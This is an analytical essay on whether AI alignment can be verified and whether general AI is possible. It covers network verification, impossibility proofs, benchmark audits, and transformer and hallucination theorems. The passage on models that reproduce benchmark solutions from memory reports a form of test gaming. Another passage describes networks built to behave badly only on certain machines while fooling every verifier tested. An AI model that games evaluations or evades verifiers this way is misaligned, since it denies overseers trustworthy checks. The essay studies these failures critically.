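The proposal is to start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and to combine them only by operations that preserve it. This gives an unlimited supply of systems that need no further checking. Not every operation preserves the property. For example, if two components each produce a number between 0 and 1, their average is also between 0 and 1, but their sum may not be.

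Halting is easy to preserve in this way because each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. Melo and colleagues argue that alignment then becomes decidable, because a checker can try all 2^*L* inputs of *L* bits and show each output to the judge. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that means about 10²³⁶ inputs, which is far too many to check in practice.

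It also needs a limit on the size of the input. Without one, the broader claim that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable is wrong. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run A for *n* steps, and print the password only if A has stopped by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it prints the password for some *n* would still solve the halting problem for A.

Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is a filter. If the judge rejects the network's output, the system instead returns a dull answer that the judge is known to accept. The combined system satisfies the judge by construction, so its designers need to prove only that the network finishes. A system that calls the network repeatedly in a loop also needs a limit on the number of steps. For this they suggest either a counter or a penalty that grows with time until stopping becomes the best choice.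 The counter is safer, because the penalty works only if the system pursues the goal it was given, which is what the designers were trying to establish.

Developers do not, however, build AI systems out of proved parts. They train a network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well, and nobody chooses the individual weights for a reason that could appear in a proof. The filter avoids this problem, but only if somebody can write the judge. A judge can easily check that a network's estimate of the chance that a picture shows a cat is between 0 and 1, but nobody has a formula for whether a piece of medical advice will harm the person who reads it. Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. If the judge is itself a trained network, the guarantee is only that the system's outputs pass that network's check.

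These are serious practical difficulties, but they are not undecidability. Rice's theorem applies only to an exactly defined property. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that people mostly understand alignment intuitively, and until someone defines it exactly, nobody can prove it decidable or undecidable.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a machine's finiteness does not help if it keeps turning into a different machine. He takes general AI to be a system that can carry out any computation and keep rewriting its own code. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle any question about one fixed finite system. He argues against a guarantee that covers every finite system by citing Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for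 every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether the sentence is true in all finite structures.

But this theorem also does not rule out proofs in particular cases. For example, a short induction proves that every race without ties has a last finisher, for any finite number of runners.

Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting itself, proving that for certain kinds of rewriting, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will leave its safety unchanged. He concludes that lasting certification is available only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, but this does not follow. Suppose a program is safe if it always halts with an even number, and each rewrite adds 2 to every output, except that an output of 0 becomes 1. This rewriting meets the conditions of his theorem and can make a safe program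 unsafe. But a program that initially outputs 2 for every input will output 4 after one rewrite, then 6, and so on. What it computes never stops changing, yet a one-line induction proves that it will always be safe.

Although that program is nothing like a general AI, it shows that a designer who chooses both the first program and the method of rewriting may be able to prove something that no algorithm can decide in general. A self-modifying system could, for example, accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as giving up some generality, but his theorem does not show how much useful ability the system would lose.

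### How large a network can people verify?

Verifiers for trained networks do not try every input. Consider a tiny network that takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and computes

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5).

Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.6. A quick estimate bounds each part separately. The first part lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is at most 1, which is too weak a bound to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the infinitely many possible inputs into two cases at *x* = 0.5. Below that point, the second part is 0 and *y* equals *x*, so *y* is less than 0.5. At or above it, *y* equals *x* − (*x* − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. So *y* never exceeds 0.6 for any input.

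Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem for such networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. They still verified properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. One property was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. They could state this exactly because the network's five inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Defining "a pedestrian is crossing" in terms of pixels is much harder.

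Verifiers have since handled much larger networks, but mostly on narrower questions. At the sixth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, in 2025, eight teams tried their programs on 25 sets of problems. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. For VGG-16, the task was to determine whether slight changes to the pixels of a particular photograph can change its label, so a proof for one photograph does not cover other photographs. The competition also included vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, but they had fewer than 100,000 weights.

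Verifying a network also depends on assumptions about hardware. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity pointed out that verifiers usually reason about exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. They built networks that detect these differences and behave badly only on certain machines, and these networks could fool every verifier they tested. A verifier that accounted for rounding on the actual machine would avoid this problem, but they argue that it would need much more computation.

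Language models are far larger. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Even with a fast enough verifier, someone would still have to state a property of GPT-3's text as exactly as Katz and colleagues stated the rule about turning right.

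## Do physics and mathematics rule out general AI?

Some authors go beyond doubts about verification and argue that nobody will ever build general AI, meaning an artificial system that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Other people use the term for a machine that can solve any problem. Such a machine is impossible because, as Majumdar points out, "any problem" includes the halting problem. But people can't solve the halting problem either, and most can't multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads, so a machine could fail at many tasks and still match human ability.

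### Minds as complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis of their 2022 book that general AI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can obtain an adequate model of the system.

Some systems are easy to model mathematically because explicit equations capture what they do. Complex systems can be modeled only partly, approximately and for limited purposes, because they evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, react differently in different contexts and have no fixed set of possible states. A human being living among other people is a complex system, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that intelligence requires the whole system to work. They cite intoxication and brain disease, in which a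 partial fault is enough to damage thinking. On this view, a partial model of a person would not be intelligent, and nobody can build a complete one.

If this is right, faster computers will not help, since nobody can write down what they should compute. Like Carnot's argument, this one does not depend on the details of future machines.

Machine learning seems to avoid this problem, because it fits a model to examples without anyone writing the equations. Some people cite the universal approximation theorems in support, which show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. They also object that the theorems assume a fixed function, whereas the right response to a situation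 keeps changing. The first objection is plainly correct. In the terms used for Drexler's machines, the theorems show that the network is possible but not that it is reachable. The second objection depends on ergodicity, an idea from statistical physics.

### A gamble with two averages

A process is ergodic for a given quantity if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic, since one die rolled a thousand times and a thousand dice rolled once each both average about 3.5.

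Landgrebe and Smith take an example of the opposite from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth factor over all players is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

a gain of 5 percent per round. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds, so that player's typical growth factor is

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949,

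a loss of about 5 percent per round.

Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,000, while the median player has 52 cents and only about 14 percent of players are ahead.

Training a network means reducing its average error on a set of examples. That average predicts its error on new cases well if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing. In a dialogue, for instance, each remark changes the context and the speakers' intentions. Low training error then does not guarantee good performance later, and no sample of human behaviour is ever adequate.

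The gamble doesn't support that conclusion, because it is non-ergodic and we could still predict the average, the middle result and the share of winners with a few lines of arithmetic. Ergodicity also depends on which quantity we follow. The logarithm of a player's money changes by −0.053 per round on average, whether we follow one player for a long time or many players at once, so its growth is ergodic. And the rules of the gamble never change, so a process can be non-ergodic even when the distribution that generates each round stays the same.

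Landgrebe and Smith accept that their simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. The obstacle would then have to be that the rules of these systems are unknown and keep changing, not non-ergodicity alone, and the argument would depend on how fast the rules change and how well a machine can adjust. Showing that success isn't guaranteed is also much weaker than proving failure. Pharmacists have no theorem that next year's patients will resemble those in last year's trials, but the medicines mostly keep working.

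### The brain as an existence proof

Brains are physical and intelligent, so physics permits intelligence. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so any supposed law of nature that forbids intelligence within those limits is wrong.

This existence proof covers brains, but a computer is a different kind of thing. Richard Jones made the same objection when Drexler's supporters cited living cells as proof that stiff molecular machines would work. To extend the proof to computers, some physicists appeal to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's original thesis is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed a physical version, in which a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary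 computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he wanted, so he introduced the universal quantum computer.

The argument from the principle is short. Quantum mechanics says that an isolated system changes over a time *t* according to the operator

*U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/*ħ*),

where *H*, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy. The brain is a finite physical system. A universal quantum computer could therefore simulate one as accurately as we like, and the simulation would do whatever the brain does.

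Landgrebe and Smith, who are strict materialists, do not reply that the mind is something more than physics. They make three other objections:

- The principle is a conjecture, and nobody has proved it.
- The simulation needs *H* and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure these.
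- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events in a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict an open environment.

The first objection is correct, and the second is their best. But they add that they claim only that nobody can obtain a model of a complex system, not that its dynamics would be uncomputable once known. This narrows the thesis from the claim that mathematics forbids an intelligent computer to the claim that nobody can build one by copying a brain particle by particle, which few people working on AI have ever planned to do.

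Simulating a brain would also require fewer measurements than they ask for, because the simulation would not have to match any actual person. Similarly, a meteorologist needs today's weather to predict tomorrow's, but can start a simulation of a realistic storm from any plausible state. The brain simulation would still need the right equations and parameters, at some level of detail that nobody has yet identified.

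Their third objection sets too high a standard for general AI. A person's life is also a single course of events, and no person can forecast an open environment. A machine that coped with such an environment as well as an ordinary person does would be a general AI.

### From "no model" to "no machine"

Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody will ever have an adequate model of the brain. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) offers some independent support. It argues that neuroscientists should not be surprised to have found few robust links between brain measurements and behaviour after nearly two centuries of looking, and that computational complexity may put some such links out of reach.

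It would still not follow that no machine can match the brain's abilities. A chess program beats every human player without containing a model of any player's brain. Its programmers modelled the rules of chess and a way of searching for good moves. Every program computes something, and in that sense "computers only run models", but a program need not model the system whose abilities it matches.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules, while general intelligence means coping with an open world. They define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. But by their account, no adequate mathematical model of those processes exists, so the brain copes with an open world without one. They would have to show that a computer needs such a model even though a brain does not, and they give no separate argument for this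 in their essay.

Brain damage shows that a brain depends on its parts, but this doesn't prove that general AI is impossible. A machine might be intelligent without those parts, just as an aeroplane flies without the feathers a bird needs.

City traffic is a fair test because human drivers and pedestrians produce it, and nobody has an adequate model of them. Since 2020, Waymo has carried members of the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in cars with nobody at the wheel. The cars measure their surroundings many times a second and correct their course, as a player could do to keep a pinball in play without predicting its path. This is not general AI, since Waymo restricts the cars to areas it has mapped and its staff can remotely advise a car that has difficulty. But it shows that, within those limits, machines can act competently in a system that nobody can adequately model.

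The book's title also claims more than its argument could establish, because an argument about what computers can model does not apply to an artificial brain that works without a program, whether it is grown from cells or built from some other material.

### A theorem about learning

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her co-authors grant that thinking is computation, so that a program for human-like behaviour exists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), they claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable. They use "general AI" to mean human-level AI that can draw on any belief to solve any new problem, and they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build it under ideal conditions.

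Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with something that a person might do in it. For every situation there is a set *B*ₛ of human-like behaviours, out of a larger set *B* of all possible behaviours. She has to find a program of at most *K* bits, for an algorithm *A*, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

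The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing, so her program only has to do slightly better than chance. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be as small as 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed power *d*. If 16 behaviours out of 1,024 are human-like, guessing succeeds 1.5625 percent of the time. With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 2, a program that succeeds 1.5626 percent of the time would be enough. Her learning method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

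The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in this problem pairs a string of *n* bits with a single bit. We know in advance that either some efficient program of at most *k* bits always predicts the single bit correctly from the string, or no program of that size does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different. A fast method for it would lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

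Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that works for every *D*. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method examples from the problem, treating each string as a situation and each bit as the human-like behaviour.
2. Test the program that it returns on new examples, and record how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
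4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

When a perfect program exists, each attempt has a fair chance of finding a program that does better than guessing. Even if that chance is only 1 percent, the probability that 500 attempts all fail is less than 1 percent. When no good program exists, the method can't return one, so its results do no better than chance on the test. Repeating the method and testing the results would therefore quickly solve an intractable problem, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

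Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their hypothetical engineer has error-free data, has to meet only a very low standard, and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They argue that real engineers have a harder job, so the theorem sets a lower limit on the difficulty of building human-like AI. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that gives the wrong response in exponentially many situations. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception.

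### Whose behaviour is it?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) traces the mistake in the impossibility proof to an inconsistent definition of *D*. The 2024 paper containing the proof introduces *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof itself treats *D* as any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every distribution of that kind, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions are too hard to learn. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

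He tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. The proof uses nothing specific to human behaviour, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection. The proof would then show that nobody can train a computer to label those photographs, but researchers have been doing so successfully since 2012. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of saying whether the average brightness of a picture is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

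This mistake, like the one about the halting problem, is to apply a general result to a particular case. Guerzhoy compares it to satisfying a list of logical conditions, which is NP-complete in general but easy when each condition mentions only two variables.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and people writing English seldom produce random strings of letters. A learning method can exploit this structure through its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some kinds of answer. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same in any corner. Children, an even better example, pick up human behaviour from a few years of experience, presumably because evolution has given them a suitable bias, though nobody knows whether engineers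 will find one as good.

Guerzhoy considers ways to repair the proof. One is to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, but nobody has such a definition. Another is to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people can encrypt a message with pencil and paper, using a secret random key that is never reused, and no machine could learn to predict the result without the key. But no other person could predict it either, so a machine that failed would be no less human-like. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij's group that nobody has shown general AI to be inevitable.

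His objection succeeds, and it also refutes the claim to have found a lower limit. Most of Dr. Ingenia's advantages make her task easier than the real one, which is safe in a proof of impossibility because if the easier task is impossible, so is the real one. But her method is also required to work on arbitrary data, which makes her task harder, possibly by far more than the advantages make it easier.

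Both sides have since repeated their positions. Van Rooij and Guest relied on the theorem again in a 2026 paper for psychologists, which Radboud University publicised with van Rooij's warning that researchers can't use AI "as if it's a cheat code". At a workshop the same year, Guerzhoy (2026) used the theorem as an example of a flawed proof and argued that many sceptical arguments about AI reduce to claims about what a machine can learn. This is a useful way to sort them because experiments can test claims about learning.

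### The price of progress

In December 2025 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let large models run on small computers, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which argues from the limits of hardware. He complains that people who discuss general AI ignore the physical reality of computation. His main points are that moving data takes more resources than calculating with it, that steady gains in ability need exponentially growing resources, and that graphics chips have little improvement left in them. His definition of general AI includes physical work, which makes the goal harder than the one considered here.

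The first point is easy to check. Suppose a language model has 70 billion one-byte weights, and the chip running it must read all of them to produce each word. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so the reading takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. Serving several hundred users at once lets them share each read of the weights, but it does not make the model faster for any one of them.

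Evidence also supports the second point. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the amount of computing used to train it. Ten times the computing reduces the error by 11 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing. If chips stop improving, spending has to grow by the same factor, and the money will run out.

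Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He pointed out that training runs use only a fraction of their chips' computing capacity, so engineers could get much more from existing hardware. He added that today's models were trained on older, smaller clusters than those now in use.

Fu's reply only postpones the problem, because a one-off gain of five or ten times does not change an exponential. More basically, nobody has shown that general AI requires halving the present prediction error, or reducing it to any other particular figure. Even a small reduction can take a model from usually failing a task to usually succeeding. Kaplan's exponent also describes only one family of models, trained in one way.

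The brain shows that present AI uses far more energy than any physical limit requires. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. By one published estimate, training GPT-3 took about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, enough for some 370 brains, and GPT-3 was far from a general AI. The comparison favors the brain because it leaves out the evolution that produced it. Neither Landauer's limit nor Lloyd's rules out machines that use much less energy. The argument from hardware is about what is achievable and affordable with present chips, so it is a forecast that a laboratory could refute by finding a more efficient method.

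### What the benchmarks measure

If no theorem settles the question, the performance of actual systems matters more. Developers report performance as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that these scores are poor evidence, and they are right about several well-known benchmarks.

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects and uses the projects' own tests to check solutions. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, became a standard measure, and the best models scored nearly 80 percent on it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting that score. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions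 from memory.

The two findings affect the score in opposite ways, since remembering solutions raises it and tests that reject correct solutions lower it. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, are flawed. If no model could pass these without remembering a solution, the highest possible score without memorization would be 84 percent. Landgrebe and Smith infer that the benchmark overstated what models can do, but the audit shows only that we can't tell whether the score was too high or too low, or by how much.

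Other audits give clearer evidence of leaked answers. In 2024 Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Knowing the subject would hardly help a model reproduce the exact wording of a wrong answer. GPT-4 did so 57 percent of the time on one popular test, so it had almost certainly seen the questions. A review of 55 studies concluded that no existing method detects such contamination reliably in all circumstances.

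Chatbot Arena avoids fixed questions by letting the public choose between two anonymous answers. But Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before one release. If 27 equally good versions have random errors of about 10 points each, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

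Another group built SWE-bench Pro partly from private commercial code to reduce contamination. Landgrebe and Smith cite scores of about 23 percent for the leading models at its release in 2025, against more than 70 percent for similar models on the older benchmark. They warn that the new problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only some of the difference. The 23 percent figure is also out of date, since by December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 55.6 percent for GPT-5.2 on the public part of the benchmark. Anyone can read the public part, so some of that rise could be due to new contamination. A score on the private part would be better evidence.

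### Problems without a published answer

Leaked answers can't explain an AI system's success on a problem that nobody had solved. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose and revise programs, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Anyone can check the new method by working through its steps.

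Such claims still need checking. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding the answers in published papers.

A claim from January 2026 held up better. GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system for writing formal proofs, produced a proof of Erdős problem 728, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the AI systems had found the proof more or less on their own. He knew of no earlier proof of the same result, though people had proved similar results by similar methods.

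Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will not cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data. A new proof is such a sequence, so these results count against the prediction in its general form. They could reply that their thesis is about open worlds, and that mathematics is a closed one with fixed rules, where a computer can check every step. This is fair, but it narrows the claim. They also say that bad benchmarks do not show general AI to be impossible, because a flawed test gives no evidence about the ability it was meant to measure.

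High scores don't prove that a system is a general AI either, even if nobody has cheated. As Majumdar argues, a score describes performance on one selection of tasks, in the proportions that the test's designers chose. Suppose a system fails only at tasks that require it to keep a promise for several months. It scores 99 percent on a test where these make up 1 percent of the tasks, but succeeds 70 percent of the time in a job where they make up 30 percent of the work.

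Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system as general AI. Such a change barely affects how often the system succeeds. For example, if general AI requires a 99 percent success rate, a system that fails only the difficult tasks stops qualifying when their share rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, but it still succeeds 98.9 percent of the time.

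## Do theorems about one kind of model bind its successors?

No theorem yet shows that every possible AI system must fall short of people, but several show what a particular kind of model cannot do. Engineers replace their models every few years. A theorem about the old kind remains true, but it applies to the new models only if they satisfy its assumptions.

### Perceptrons

In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a machine that learns to classify patterns from examples. Its central part is a threshold unit, a crude model of a nerve cell. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's simple rule for adjusting the weights after each mistake provably finds weights that classify every example correctly, if such weights exist.

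For some tasks they do not exist. Exclusive-or, or XOR, is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Neither input is on, and the output is 0: 0 ≤ *t*
- Only the first is on, and the output is 1: *w*₁ > *t*
- Only the second is on, and the output is 1: *w*₂ > *t*
- Both are on, and the output is 0: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

Adding the two middle lines gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*, which contradicts the last line.

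Two layers of the same units can compute exclusive-or. In the first layer, unit A outputs 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 0.5, and unit B outputs 1 if it is above 1.5. The second layer has one unit, which outputs 1 if A − B is above 0.5. With one input on, A is 1 and B is 0, so the network outputs 1. With both on, A and B are both 1, and it outputs 0.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a much stronger result about parity in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Parity is 1 when an odd number of *n* inputs are on. XOR is parity with two inputs. Their perceptron has a layer of detectors in front of the threshold unit, and each detector may compute any function of the inputs connected to it. They proved that computing parity requires at least one detector connected to all *n* inputs, however many detectors there are.

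Suppose no detector depends on more than *k* inputs. Averaging the weighted total over every reordering of the inputs gives a polynomial of degree at most *k* in *m*, the number of inputs that are on. Reordering does not affect parity, so this average must be above the threshold when *m* is odd and not above it when *m* is even. It therefore crosses the threshold *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree at most *k* can cross at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

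Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute more. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. But nobody had a good way to train the earlier layers. The book offered no theorem about this. It reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

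Many readers did not separate the judgment from the theorems. Papert (1988) wrote that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, although it had shown "something much less than this". He compared neural networks to Snow White, who was believed dead because a pig's heart was taken for hers. He also admitted that the book had been misleading.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation could train networks with several layers. The method replaces the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth curve, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the error, and adjust all the weights to reduce it. XOR and parity were among the first problems used to demonstrate it. The intuitive judgment was wrong, but the theorems remain true of the machines they describe.

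It is harder to establish how much research the book prevented. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. He argues that scientific results can always be interpreted in more than one way, so the proofs alone could not have settled it. The interpretation that won suited symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and which already had strong laboratories and generous funding. According to Kube-Dojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an online history, Olazaran quotes an Office of Naval Research official on how far support for symbolic AI from ARPA, a Pentagon agency, exceeded the navy's support for Rosenblatt.

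The timing also suggests that the book deepened a decline that had already begun. By the mid-1960s Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had shifted from neural networks to adaptive filters for signals, partly because it could not train networks with several layers. Some research continued after 1969, including Kunihiko Fukushima's work in Japan on networks that recognise images.

Olazaran goes further and says that technical superiority results from the closing of a controversy and so cannot be what closes it. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that researchers in the 1960s lacked a method for training networks with several layers, and that interest revived when a working method became widely known.

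### Transformers

Most language models today are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them all through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each token collect information from others. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, predicts the next token.

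William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single forward pass can compute only what a class of circuits called TC⁰ can compute. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates are threshold units like Rosenblatt's. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), they restated the limit by showing that anything such a transformer computes can be written as a sentence in a logic that has "all", "some" and "most".

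The proof works because arithmetic requires little circuit depth. A threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can add or multiply a long list of numbers, or divide one number by another. A transformer does a fixed number of such operations one after another, so a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute its whole forward pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A value can then identify any position in the text, since 20 bits can number a million tokens. With unlimited precision, a single value could hold the whole text, and the proof would no longer work. Real models use a fixed precision, often 16 bits or fewer, so the assumption allows more precision than they have.

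The limit seems to exclude a shell game in which five cups each hide a different coin, a text lists *n* swaps of two cups, and the task is to find where every coin ends up. A result David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that circuits in TC⁰ can do this for every *n* only if they can also evaluate every logical formula, which most experts doubt. *Let Me Think!* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about deciding whether two points in a network of lines are connected. Both conclusions are conditional, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is weaker than ordinary polynomial-time computing.

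We also can't tell from the theorem how many swaps a particular model can handle. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. A model with 100 layers might have enough depth for any list that would fit in its memory. But if the experts are right, it cannot handle lists of every length with the same number of layers.

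People follow a shell game by updating the arrangement after each swap, and a language model can do the same by writing out its steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. After writing each token, the model runs another forward pass with that token added to the input. Each pass is as shallow as before, but it builds on the results of earlier passes, so the total depth grows with the number of steps.

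The table combines results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, and from a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). All the results assume the same logarithmic precision.

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still nothing outside TC⁰ |
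| About *n* | The shell game and anything else that needs only a fixed amount of memory, but nothing that takes more than about *n*² time |
| A fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

A few steps don't help because a shallow circuit can check all the possible chains in parallel and pick out the one the model would have written. If each step is one of two symbols, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains, but 1,000 steps allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too many to check this way.

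The exact match with polynomial time relies on an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Precision matters less once the model can write many steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, even with constant precision, a transformer that writes polynomially many steps can solve any problem that polynomial-size circuits can. This class includes every polynomial-time problem, and it allows a different circuit for each input length.

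The bound applies to a single pass, though some people took it as evidence that transformers could not reason step by step. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had already found that large models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The newer models use thousands of passes, each of which stays within the bound.

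Neither kind of result shows what training will produce, and the universal approximation theorems don't either. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that they studied what a transformer can express, not what it can learn.

### Hallucination

Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, such as the title of a book that does not exist. Researchers call this hallucination, and several papers claim to prove it inevitable. The papers define the word differently, and how much each proof implies depends on the definition it uses.

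*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) defines a hallucination as any answer that differs from that of a "ground truth" function *f*. The proof lists every state of every model in some set, during and after training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂, …, and every possible input as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …. It then defines *f*(*s*ₖ) as some answer other than the one *h*ₖ gives, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If *f*(*s*ₖ) instead differs from the answers of all the models from *h*₀ to *h*ₖ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof works for any set of models that a computer could list, so it covers transformers of every size and any later kind of model that runs on a computer.

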